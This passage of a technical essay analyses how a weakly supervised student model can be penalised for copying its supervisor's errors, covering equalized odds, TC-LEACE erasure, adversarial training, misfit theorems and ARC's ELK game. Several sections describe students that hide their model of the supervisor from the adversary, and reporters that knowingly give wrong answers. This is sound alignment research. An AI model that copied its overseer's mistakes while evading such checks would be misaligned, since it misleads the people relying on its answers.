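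The last two rows of the table show that the conditional penalty doesn't make a student accurate. A student that always answers yes passes, as does one that flips a coin, and so would one that gets every question wrong. The condition requires only that the student's mistakes be unrelated to the supervisor's. Accuracy has to come from the task loss, but that loss uses the weak labels, so it also encourages the student to copy the supervisor.

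Dependence on S given Y is a problem only to the extent that the supervisor's errors can be predicted from the question. Burns and colleagues compared weak labels that were equally accurate but had differently structured errors, and found that the student barely improved on its supervisor when the errors were very easy to simulate.

### The same condition in fairness research

Fairness researchers reached this condition first. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds, which requires a prediction to be independent of a protected attribute, such as race, given the true outcome. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. They objected to a common standard, demographic parity, which requires the decision to be independent of the attribute without conditioning on the outcome. If loan default rates differ between groups, that standard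 rules out even a perfect predictor of default.

If S takes the place of the protected attribute, the penalty on S corresponds to demographic parity and the conditional penalty corresponds to equalized odds. For a yes/no task, equalized odds means that among questions whose true answer is yes, the student answers yes at the same rate whether the supervisor answered yes or no. The same must hold among questions whose true answer is no.

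The definition also covers scores. If a student's probability of yes satisfies equalized odds, then so does any answer obtained by applying a threshold to it. The reverse doesn't hold, because a student could answer every question correctly but give the correct answer a probability of 0.99 where the supervisor is right and 0.6 where the supervisor is wrong. Its answers would satisfy equalized odds even though its probabilities would not, so an adversary given the probabilities is a stricter test than one given only the answers.

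Hardt and colleagues enforce the condition after training, by randomizing some of a finished predictor's answers, depending on the person's group, until the error rates match across groups. This can't fix a student that copies the supervisor. Its answer is identical to S, so within each value of S its output contains no information about the truth, and every adjusted version that satisfies equalized odds is a guess. The method also fails for a student that copies only the false yeses. That student says yes whenever the supervisor does, so its answers to those questions contain no information about the truth, and equalizing the error rates makes its answers to the other questions equally uninformative. A penalty during training gives the student a chance to find the missing information.

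They also prove that no criterion built only from the joint frequencies of truth, output and attribute can distinguish between different causes of the same frequencies. A student that fails the condition may have copied its supervisor, or both may have made mistakes on the same hard questions.

### Proposition 1: guarding S overall and guarding it given Y are incompatible

The 700-question limit above is one case of a general result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, which concerns a task label and a sensitive attribute. Here these are Y and S. Write

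$$\beta = P(Y=\text{yes}\mid S=\text{yes}) - P(Y=\text{yes}\mid S=\text{no})$$

which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the running example and is zero only if the supervisor's answer says nothing about the truth. A linear score t is a weighted sum of the coordinates of H plus a constant.

**Proposition 1(a).** Suppose that β is not zero and that H linearly guards S. Then no linear score t of H has both of these properties:

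- Among questions with the same true answer, t has the same average whether the supervisor said yes or no.
- The average of t differs between true-yes and true-no questions.

A score without the first property leaks information about S beyond what the truth reveals, and a score without the second is useless for the task, at least on average. The proof has four steps.

1. Let g₁ be the average of t on true-yes questions and g₀ its average on true-no questions. If t has the first property, these averages stay the same whatever the supervisor said.
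2. Let p₁ be the share of true yeses among the questions to which the supervisor said yes. The average of t on those questions is p₁g₁ + (1 − p₁)g₀, or g₀ + p₁(g₁ − g₀). With p₀ for the corresponding share where the supervisor said no, the average there is g₀ + p₀(g₁ − g₀).
3. The difference between the two averages is (p₁ − p₀)(g₁ − g₀), which is β(g₁ − g₀).
4. Because H linearly guards S, every linear score of H has the same average for both of the supervisor's answers. So β(g₁ − g₀) = 0, and since β isn't zero, g₁ = g₀. The score doesn't have the second property.

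Part (b) of the proposition is the nonlinear version. If H is fully independent of S, then no score of any kind can be both independent of S given Y and informative about Y. The proof is the same, except that the share of questions on which t exceeds a threshold replaces the average of t. This holds for every threshold, so t must have the same distribution for true yeses and true noes.

A linear score that stays useful under global guarding therefore has to leak. Suppose the average gap between true yeses and true noes is d, both where the supervisor says yes and where it says no. To equalize the overall averages of these two groups, the score must be βd lower where the supervisor says yes than where it says no, for the same true answer. In the running example, βd is 0.6d. The gap between a true yes and a true no that the supervisor both got right then shrinks from d to 0.4d, and 64% of all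 pairs of a true yes and a true no are of this type. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a formula for the resulting loss when scores are normally distributed. If d is two standard deviations, the chance that a random true yes outscores a random true no falls from 0.92 to 0.79.

Part (a) applies only to linear predictors that take H as input. A student's upper layers are nonlinear and could in principle undo the offset, so linearly guarding S might harm the student less than these numbers indicate. It would then also protect less, because the same layers could recover S.

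### Deriving task-conditional LEACE

LEACE makes the covariance between H and S zero. To see what else this removes, split the covariance by true answer. Let c_yes and c_no be the covariance of H with S among the true-yes and the true-no questions, μ_yes and μ_no the average representations of the two classes, and ρ_yes and ρ_no the shares of each class to which the supervisor says yes. With q for the share of true yeses, the law of total covariance gives

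$$\Sigma_{HS} = q\,c_{\text{yes}} + (1-q)\,c_{\text{no}} + q(1-q)(\rho_{\text{yes}}-\rho_{\text{no}})(\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}})$$

The terms with c_yes and c_no represent the information H contains about S beyond the truth. The last term arises because H contains information about the truth, and the truth predicts S. LEACE erases the sum of these terms, so it removes some of the information about the truth along with the information about the supervisor.

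The equation also holds after any edit. If the edit makes the left side zero and the two classes still have different averages, then c_yes and c_no can't both be zero. This is Proposition 1(a) for the whole representation. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance with the task label, therefore must leave some leakage within the classes. Plain LEACE can leave some even when β is zero, because it removes only one direction and c_yes and c_no may point in two different directions.

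The remedy is to erase c_yes and c_no and leave the last term alone. This requires no new theory. Define two variables, one for each true answer:

$$T_{\text{yes}} = \begin{cases} S-\rho_{\text{yes}} & \text{if } Y=\text{yes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad T_{\text{no}} = \begin{cases} S-\rho_{\text{no}} & \text{if } Y=\text{no}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the running example, T_yes is 0.2 on a true yes that the supervisor got right, −0.8 on one that it got wrong, and 0 on every true no. Both variables average zero, so the covariance of H with T_yes is just the average of their product, which is q times c_yes. For T_no it is (1 − q) times c_no. LEACE is the smallest affine edit that makes a covariance zero, so applying it to the pair (T_yes, T_no) gives the smallest one that does this for S within both classes:

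$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,P_C\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(x-\mu)$$

This is the LEACE formula, except that P_C projects onto the span of the whitened c_yes and c_no, so the edit removes at most two dimensions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this edit task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE).

Take a student whose representation has two coordinates, the correct answer and the supervisor's answer, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Both c_yes and c_no are then (0, 0.16), and Σ_HS is (0.15, 0.25). The edits give:

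| True answer | Supervisor's answer | Questions | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 400 | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| yes | no | 100 | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| no | no | 400 | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |
| no | yes | 100 | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |

LEACE erases the second coordinate, but it also changes the first, which held only the truth. To equalize the first coordinate's averages, it subtracts 0.3 where the supervisor said yes and adds 0.3 where it said no. Anyone who knows the true answer can then work out the supervisor's answer from the first coordinate. TC-LEACE leaves the first coordinate unchanged and replaces the supervisor's answer in the second with the best guess from the truth, 0.8 or 0.2, so nothing in the edited representation distinguishes the questions that the supervisor got wrong.

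After TC-LEACE, a probe can still predict S to the extent that the truth predicts it. In this example the probe would be right 80% of the time, so a developer who checks the edit with an ordinary probe would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

Fitting TC-LEACE takes examples with both Y and S. As with plain LEACE, the finished edit needs no labels, and its guarantee is linear and exact only on the data used for fitting. (On chest X-rays, nonlinear attackers could still read the attribute within each diagnosis.) The sample size is a serious obstacle for a student. For n trusted questions in a class and d dimensions, the paper estimates that a linear score aligned with the leftover signal could reach an AUROC of about

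$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2n\,\rho(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the share of the class to which the supervisor says yes. With 4,096 dimensions and the running example's error rate, bringing this down to 0.55 would take about 800,000 trusted questions per class. The estimate is pessimistic, because a real attacker would have to find the leftover direction from its own data. Still, a developer with that many trusted answers would hardly need a weak supervisor.

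### Training against an adversary that sees the truth

A conditional adversary on the output needs much less data, since its only inputs are the student's probability and the true answer. The method comes from Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018). To enforce demographic parity, they train an adversary to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output. To enforce equalized odds, they also give the adversary the true label. The adversary can then use the label to predict the attribute, so the output helps only if it adds information about the attribute beyond what the label provides.

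Adapted to a student, with the truth known on only some questions, each training step would go as follows:

1. Compute the task loss on a batch of weakly labeled questions.
2. On a batch of trusted questions, give the adversary the student's probability of yes together with Y, and train it to predict S.
3. Update the student to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss.
4. From time to time, freeze the student, train a fresh adversary on one part of the trusted set and test it on another.

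For the third step, Zhang and colleagues use a modified form of gradient reversal. With g for the gradient of the task loss and h for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights θ, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(g - \text{proj}_h\,g - \alpha h\big)$$

The middle term removes the part of the task gradient that lies along h. Suppose g is (3, 4) and h is (1, 0). Plain gradient reversal with λ = 1 gives (2, 4), so the student still lowers its first weight, which lowers the adversary's loss. The projection removes the 3, and with α = 1 the combined gradient is (−1, 4). The first weight now rises, which raises the adversary's loss, and the second falls, which lowers the task loss. If the adversary received R without Y, it would have the same target as the task head. The gradients g and h would then tend to lie along the same line, and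 the projection would remove most of the task gradient.

A short proof shows that the adversary's loss should settle at the uncertainty about S that remains once Y is known. A perfect adversary's loss equals the uncertainty about S that remains once both R and Y are known. This can't exceed the uncertainty that remains once Y alone is known, and the two are equal only if R adds no information about S beyond what Y provides. In the running example, an adversary that knows only the truth assigns a probability of 0.8 to the supervisor agreeing with the truth, for a loss of 0.50. A student passes if no adversary can get a loss below 0.50. The copying student fails because the loss against it would fall to zero.

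The proof assumes that the adversary is as good as possible. Zhang and colleagues prove separately that if training converges, it converges to a predictor that gives the adversary no advantage. That second proof requires losses that are convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, and they acknowledge that neural networks usually don't meet these assumptions.

The adversary can be small, but it must be able to treat true yeses and true noes differently. Zhang and colleagues give it the predictor's probability, sharpened toward 0 or 1, and the products of that probability with y and with 1 − y. Without the products, a student's answers could agree with the supervisor's errors on true yeses and disagree with them on true noes, and the two effects could cancel. For a student, it also seems sensible to include Y by itself. Otherwise, if the student always says no with certainty,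 every input is zero and the adversary can't represent the 80% and 20% base rates.

The method was tested on census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. Before debiasing, the predictor missed 45% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. Afterwards it missed 45% and 43%. The false positive rate rose from 2% to 6% for women and fell from 9% to 7% for men, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The method roughly equalized the odds, but for high earners it did so almost entirely by missing more of the men. A student could fail in the same way by making more mistakes on the questions its supervisor gets right.

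Training was also fragile. Without adjustments, the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, so Zhang and colleagues had to increase α steadily while shrinking the predictor's step size. The same drift in a student would move it toward the penalty that penalizes correct predictions. The census experiment was also easier than the student's case because its predictor was a simple logistic regression and trained on true labels throughout.

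### What the trusted set must contain

All these conditional methods depend on trusted questions that the supervisor gets wrong. If a trusted set contains none, the adversary can predict S perfectly from Y alone, so it doesn't constrain the student and every student passes. TC-LEACE also fails, because S doesn't vary within either class, so c_yes and c_no are zero and the edit changes nothing.

We should expect trusted sets of this kind in practice. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets in which automatic measurements stand in for the truth. One contains short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault, followed by three checks on whether the diamond is still inside. Its 5,000 trusted programs use only simple actions, which never fool the checks. Among its 20,000 untrusted programs, 10% pass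 all three checks although the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues stress that developers can't simply collect the truth for some of the untrusted programs, because these represent cases that people don't understand. If the supervisor's answer is "all three checks passed", then S equals Y wherever the truth is known, so S doesn't vary once Y is fixed and a conditional penalty has no effect.

Having some errors in the trusted set may not be enough. The student that copies only the false yeses would pass if all the trusted errors were false noes. Similarly, if the supervisor errs only on double negatives in the trusted set, the set gives no protection against a student that copies the supervisor's arithmetic mistakes.

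### Why not train on the trusted labels?

A developer who knows the correct answers to questions the supervisor gets wrong could simply fine-tune the student on those answers. The strength of this objection depends on how many trusted labels there are. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured the trade-off between label quantity and quality on yes/no versions of standard language tasks. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, produced by a half-billion-parameter model, at $0.10. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter student on weak labels, followed by correct ones.

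Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of up to $64. A mixture beat either kind alone at about $256 to $512, and buying only correct labels worked best from $1,024 upward. In a comparison on three of the tasks, accuracy was 70% at $65, 77% at $257 and 87% at $4,097. Nine in ten labels in the best mixture at $257 were weak, so on the order of a hundred were correct.

So the objection succeeds at large budgets but not in the middle range, where the weak labels still add something. But the middle range appears to shrink as students get stronger. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Mallen and Belrose found that 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter model knew, whereas 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. They call the GPT-4o-mini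 result weak evidence because that model's training and fine-tuning differed in several other ways. MMLU also resembles material models see in pretraining, so it may understate how many labels an unfamiliar task would need.

Even in the middle range, an adversary would have to beat the simple two-stage procedure of training on weak labels first and correct labels second. Mallen and Belrose didn't make this comparison. An adversary might not add much, because once a student answers every trusted question correctly and with full confidence, its output there equals Y, and the conditional penalty on those questions is already zero. The penalty can then help only by changing how the student behaves on questions outside the trusted set, and neither Proposition 1 nor the proofs about the adversary cover that. A student with enough capacity could also memorize the trusted answers and copy the supervisor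 everywhere else, so the fresh adversary needs trusted questions that the student hasn't trained on.

### Why representations are harder to clean than outputs

A developer could instead apply the conditional adversary to the representation H rather than the output R, which would be sufficient in principle. The student computes R from H, so R can't contain more information about S than H does, a standard fact that Belrose and colleagues cite in arguing for erasure. If H is independent of S given Y, then R is too. But a capable student may be unable to make H independent of S given Y, as the double-negative example shows.

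Suppose the supervisor's 200 errors are exactly the 200 questions that contain a double negative. A student that parses these questions correctly has to represent the double negative somewhere. Since the supervisor is wrong when a question contains one and right otherwise, a probe that sees this feature and the true answer Y can predict S perfectly, even if the student has never represented anything about the supervisor as such. An adversary on H would push the student to drop the feature. At a layer where the student is still working out the answer, dropping it would make the student misread the same questions that the supervisor misreads.

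The same problem arises with any supervisor whose answer depends only on the question, including a small model that always gives the same answer to the same question. If H preserves the question, a powerful enough probe can recompute S by running the supervisor's procedure on it. Every such probe will fail only if H loses the information that separates the supervisor's errors from its correct answers within each class. A weaker probe might fail where a stronger one succeeds, but the student's upper layers may be stronger than either.

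The output doesn't have this problem, because the student has already processed the double negative by then. A truthful student's answer depends on the double negative only through its effect on the question's meaning. Among questions with the same true answer, the output is therefore the same with or without a double negative, even though earlier layers still encode it.

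## Proofs about the loss: fitting weak labels against hiding their errors

The task loss rewards a student for matching the supervisor on every question, while the conditional penalty punishes any match that the true answer doesn't explain. When the supervisor's errors are predictable, no student can fully satisfy both, so the strength of the penalty determines whether the truthful student or the copying student scores better.

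### What independence costs

Suppose that the student's output is independent of the supervisor's answer given the truth, and that the student answers a share t of the questions correctly. On a yes/no question the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. With a supervisor who is right 80% of the time, they agree on a share

$$0.8\,t + 0.2\,(1-t) = 0.2 + 0.6\,t$$

of the questions. This is at most 80%, and only a student with perfect accuracy reaches it. A student that makes 100 random mistakes in the running example has an accuracy of 90% and should agree with the supervisor on 74% of the questions. The student that copies only the false yeses is also 90% accurate, but it agrees on 90%.

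A developer can use the formula as a quick check on a trusted set. Agreement well above 0.2 + 0.6t suggests that the student and the supervisor make the same mistakes. Agreement at the predicted level doesn't prove independence, because a student could copy the supervisor's false yeses and do unusually well on the false noes. The formula also assumes that the supervisor is equally accurate on true yeses and true noes. If it isn't, the developer should apply the formula to each class separately.

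Independence also limits how low the loss can go. If the student's output contains no information about S beyond what the truth Y provides, its loss on the weak labels can't fall below H(S|Y), the uncertainty about S that remains once Y is known. In the running example this is 0.50 nats, which equals the 0.72 bits of the previous section (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

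### A threshold at λ = 1

The derivation that follows is original and doesn't come from a published paper. Let training minimize

$$J = H(S\mid R) + \lambda\, I(R;S\mid Y)$$

The first term is the lowest weak-label loss that a student with output R can have, and the second is the conditional penalty with weight λ. Three steps give a lower bound:

1. Learning Y in addition to R can't increase the uncertainty about S, so H(S|R) ≥ H(S|R,Y).
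2. By the definition of conditional mutual information, H(S|R,Y) = H(S|Y) − I(R;S|Y).
3. Therefore J ≥ H(S|Y) + (λ − 1) I(R;S|Y).

When λ is above 1, the last term can't be negative, so J is at least H(S|Y). The truthful student reaches this value, so it is optimal. Any student that achieves the same value must reveal the true answer to every question, and it must give that answer a probability of 0.8 to get its actual loss down to 0.50.

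If λ is below 1, the last term is negative, and it is lowest when I(R;S|Y) reaches its maximum, H(S|Y). J is therefore at least λH(S|Y). The copying student reaches this bound, so it minimizes J. At λ = 1, the two students have the same J.

| Student | Label loss | Penalty | J at λ = 0.5 | J at λ = 1 | J at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copies only the false yeses | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
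| Copying | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Always answers yes | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The threshold is 1 regardless of the supervisor's accuracy, and the optimal student switches there from copying every error to copying none. If the errors are only partly predictable, the threshold is still 1, but the optimal student below it predicts the supervisor as accurately as the questions allow. The last row shows that the task loss rules out the uninformative students that the penalty alone would allow.

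With the conditional penalty, the truth remains the best answer however large λ becomes, but an adversary that isn't given Y destroys the training signal once λ is above 1.

### How the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes an exact measure of the mutual information, a known true answer for every question, and a student that can work out the truth.

A real adversary's loss on fresh questions can't fall below H(S|R,Y) on average, so the information it detects is at most I(R;S|Y) and usually less. If it detects a quarter of what the copying student reveals, copying the weak labels has a lower loss than answering truthfully until λ reaches 4. If it detects nothing, copying has the lower loss at every λ. Elazar and Goldberg's fresh probe found information that the adversary had missed. Training tends to widen this gap because it pushes the student toward whatever the adversary fails to detect.

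The gap can be as large as the penalty. The student from the previous section always answers correctly but is less confident where the supervisor is wrong, and an adversary that sees only its yes or no measures zero. Training favors such a student because its loss on the weak labels can be as low as 0.14 instead of 0.50. The student is harmless as long as people use only its answers. Giving the adversary the probability closes the gap for a yes/no question, but a long written answer can carry the same information in many more ways.

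The truth is known only on the trusted set, so even a large λ doesn't penalize copying a kind of error that is missing from that set. The trusted labels may also contain mistakes. If they do, the derivation still holds with the trusted labels in place of Y, so for λ above 1 the optimal student reproduces the trusted labels, including their mistakes. The truthful student does worse if the truth still helps predict S once the trusted label is known. ARC's objection about a reporter that simulates a more careful human therefore applies to this penalty too.

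A student that can't work out every answer needs a stronger penalty. If it is 90% accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's, its loss is 0.57, and it beats the copying student only when λ is above 1.15. If a student has no idea of the truth and doesn't copy, the best it can do is a constant guess, with a loss of 0.69. The constant guess beats copying when λ is above 1.39, and the student then learns nothing useful.

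### The misfit theorem

Students in weak-to-strong experiments often outperform their supervisors without any penalty. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace this gain to the labels that the student fails to fit. They measure the distance between two functions by their average squared difference, and call the distance between the trained student and its supervisor the misfit. They prove that

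$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

where both errors are distances from the truth. The theorem has four conditions:

- The task is to predict a number, and training minimizes squared error.
- The student's representation is fixed, and training chooses a function of it from a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear functions qualify.
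- The set contains the truth.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor over the whole data distribution.

The supervisor can be any function. The proof is geometric. Since the set is convex, the student can move in a straight line from its trained position toward the truth without leaving the set. A small step in that direction can't bring it closer to the supervisor, because it is already at the closest point in the set. The angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth, which is the inequality.

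The two-coordinate representation from the previous section, which holds the correct answer and the supervisor's answer, shows what the theorem means for erasure. The supervisor's squared error is 0.20. A linear student trained on the weak labels gives:

| Representation | Misfit | Student's error | Is the truth still a linear function of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 0.20 | yes |
| After LEACE on S | 0.25 | 0.25 | no |
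| After TC-LEACE | 0.16 | 0.04 | yes |

With the unedited representation, the student reproduces the supervisor and doesn't improve on it. After LEACE, it can only predict 0.5 every time, so it has the largest misfit and error. After TC-LEACE, it predicts 0.8 for a true yes and 0.2 for a true no. Its error is then lower than the supervisor's by exactly its misfit, and with a threshold at 0.5 it answers every question correctly. So a larger misfit helps only if the student can still represent the truth.

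Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal in their simulations. When the student had a better representation than its supervisor, the gain in accuracy roughly equaled the misfit. When they swapped the two models, the misfit instead equaled the accuracy the student lost. A large student pretrained on too little data also lost accuracy in this way, because the smaller supervisor had learned the better representation.

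They relax the last two conditions in a second theorem, which adds potentially large error terms to account for a truth slightly outside the set and for a finite sample. In tests on predicting properties of molecules, they ranked weak supervisors by error minus misfit, the theorem's upper bound on the student's error. On one dataset, this ranking picked the supervisor that produced the best student. On another, it picked a supervisor whose student had an error of 5.00, when the best available was 3.84. On a third, some bounds were negative, even though squared error cannot be negative.

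### Extensions to classification

Charikar and colleagues didn't cover classification, the usual setting for weak labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) and *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently proved versions for it. Both measure misfit by the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimizes the forward version, which averages over the supervisor's probabilities. The reverse version averages over the student's, so it penalizes the student less for leaving out answers to which the supervisor gives some probability.

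Suppose the supervisor in the running example gives its own answer a probability of 0.9, and the student's representation contains only the truth. The student then learns to give the correct answer a probability of 0.74 under forward KL and 0.79 under reverse KL. But both divergences are zero when the student matches the supervisor exactly, so reverse KL doesn't discourage copying if the student is able to do it.

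The convexity condition is also harder to meet in classification. The usual final layer converts linear scores to probabilities with a softmax, and the average of two of its outputs is generally not an output it could produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suggest fitting a weighted average of k outputs instead, and bound the remaining error by a quantity that shrinks as k grows.

In an earlier paper, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Yao, Yang and the same colleagues prove an upper bound on the student's gain without assuming convexity or that the student can reach the truth. The gain is at most a constant times the square root of the student's disagreement with the supervisor. Training on weak labels minimizes this disagreement, so the more closely the student fits the labels, the less it can improve on them. Early stopping and confidence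 losses both discourage such a close fit.

### Errors that a student can't copy cheaply

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the gain by similarities between questions instead of the shape of the student's function set. They study classification and treat the supervisor's label as a fixed function of the input, so the errors aren't random. They use the term "pseudolabel correction" for cases where a student is more accurate than the labels it learned from.

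Their argument uses neighborhoods, such as the set of paraphrases of a text. Suppose that the supervisor misreads double negatives, but that each such question has two plainly worded paraphrases in the training data, which the supervisor labels correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike can copy the error only by getting both plain versions wrong, so it loses two matches for every one it gains. For questions with the same true answer, the theorem in its simpler form is

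$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{weak-label error} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,u$$

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, and u is the share of questions on which the student gives some neighbor a different answer. The number c measures expansion, which is roughly how reliably large sets of correctly labeled questions have neighbors among the mislabeled ones. The bound also requires the student to fit the weak labels reasonably well. It guarantees correction when its right-hand side is below α, which requires a large c and a small u.

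Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a linear classifier on a pretrained text representation. The rule mislabeled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student mislabeled at most 4% of them across five runs, close to the bound of 5%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. Measured expansion was lower for these reviews, and the bound of 37% was above the rule's own error rate, so it didn't guarantee any correction.

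The condition on the student matters more here than in Charikar and colleagues' theorem, where any misfit helps if the assumptions hold. A student that only counts words could fit the rule perfectly by looking for "incredible" and "horrible", and would correct none of the rule's errors. A capable student could also learn to treat a double negative differently from its paraphrase, if that lowered its loss. Training it to give paraphrases the same answer would counter this without any true answers, as long as the supervisor doesn't make the same error on all the paraphrases.

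### Recovering the best classifier with a fairness constraint

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a constraint on the student can sometimes correct for errors in the labels. They consider two groups of people, where Group A's labels are correct but labelers wrongly mark a random share ν of Group B's positives as negative. The constraint is Equal Opportunity, which requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group's members who are labeled positive. This is one of the two conditions in equalized odds, and the developer checks it on the biased labels.

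Take a hypothetical 1,000 applicants, 750 in Group A and 250 in Group B. The best possible classifier accepts half of each group and is wrong about 10% of applicants at random. If labelers reject 60% of Group B's positives, the mismatches with the biased labels are:

| Classifier | Mismatches in A | Mismatches in B | Total | Equal Opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 75 | 85 | 160 | yes |
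| Best for A, rejects all of B | 75 | 50 | 125 | no |
| Rejects everyone | 375 | 50 | 425 | yes |

Without the constraint, training prefers to reject all of Group B. With it, a classifier that rejects all of B must also reject everyone labeled positive in A, which costs far more than it saves. The best classifier passes because random flips remove accepted and rejected positives in proportion, leaving an acceptance rate of 90% in both groups. With r for Group B's share of the population and η for the best classifier's error rate, it wins whenever

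$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\big) > 0$$

The left side is 0.53 in this example. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also let η vary from person to person, but still assume that labelers flip labels at random.

Full equalized odds fails under this kind of bias. The best classifier accepts 10% of the people labeled negative in Group A but 40% in Group B, where many of the negative labels are wrong. Equalized odds requires these rates to be equal, so enforcing it on the biased labels would rule out the best classifier. A developer who replaced Y with the weak label in a conditional penalty could make the same mistake.

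For a weakly supervised student, Group B would be a kind of question on which the supervisor is unreliable. Suppose the task is to decide whether a program has a bug, and the supervisor judges short programs well but overlooks 60% of the bugs in long ones. The constraint would then require that, among the programs the supervisor called buggy, the student flag the same share of long ones as short ones. Applying the constraint requires no true answers, which would be a big advantage over the conditional penalty. But the developer must know which programs the supervisor judges unreliably, and bugs must be equally common in long and short programs.

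The mapping fails when the overlooked bugs aren't random. If the supervisor misses one recognizable type of bug, a capable student can learn to miss it too. That student flags every program the supervisor called buggy, long or short, so it satisfies the constraint perfectly and has zero loss. Blum and Stangl's proof avoids this case because it assumes random flips, which no classifier can predict.

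False alarms can make the constraint exclude a truthful student while still allowing one that copies the weak labels. Sharma and Deshpande give a formula for the acceptance rate when labels flip in both directions. If 20% of the "buggy" labels on long programs are wrong and those on short programs are all correct, a truthful student flags 80% of the long programs labeled buggy and all of the short ones, which violates the constraint.

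### As the student gets stronger

Each of these gains depends on the student being unable to represent the supervisor within its function set, to separate a question from its paraphrases, or to predict a random flip. A stronger student with more data has fewer such limits. If the supervisor's errors follow any pattern in the questions, a strong enough student should eventually learn it.

An idealized Bayesian learner shows how quickly this could happen. In the running example, each weak label favors copying over truth by 0.72 bits on average. Suppose that describing the supervisor's errors takes 1,000 bits more than describing the truth alone, so the learner starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against copying. After about 1,400 labels, copying would become more likely than truth. Neural networks don't learn this way, so the figure isn't a forecast, but a typical fine-tuning set has more labels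 than that. Halving the weight of every label would only double the number needed. To prevent copying, the developer would have to cap the total weight of the weak labels, however many there are.

A student only slightly stronger than its supervisor may be unable to copy it exactly. The student could know every rule the supervisor uses but fail to predict which rule the supervisor will apply to a given question. Exact imitation can take much more capability than the supervisor has, which may partly explain why weak-to-strong training works when the capability gap is moderate.

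The limit would not apply to an exact conditional penalty with λ above 1, because each new question increases both the reward and the penalty for copying. An adversary gives the same protection only if it can still detect the supervisor's errors however the stronger student encodes them.

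## Worst-case constructions: a student that hides its model of the supervisor

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied such adversaries theoretically, by trying to describe a student that copies its supervisor and still avoids the penalty. ARC calls the student the reporter, and the weak supervisor is a person. It calls a truthful reporter a direct translator and one that copies the supervisor a human simulator.

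### A game between a builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe ARC's method as a game. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which that strategy might fail, including how the predictor works and how people reason. The builder then describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that it could produce instead. The builder can still win by showing that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that training would favor the honest reporter. Otherwise the strategy counts as broken, however unlikely the world is.

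The breaker wins only if the dishonest reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question, and the model understands the question and knows the answer is wrong. The thief's fake diamond qualifies, because a model that predicts the fake will appear on camera very likely knows that the real diamond is gone.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose this standard because it fears that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. Working on paper also lets ARC check many strategies in the time it would take to implement one. But a strategy that fails this standard might still work well on every model anyone trains. ARC acknowledged in its contest rules, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice".

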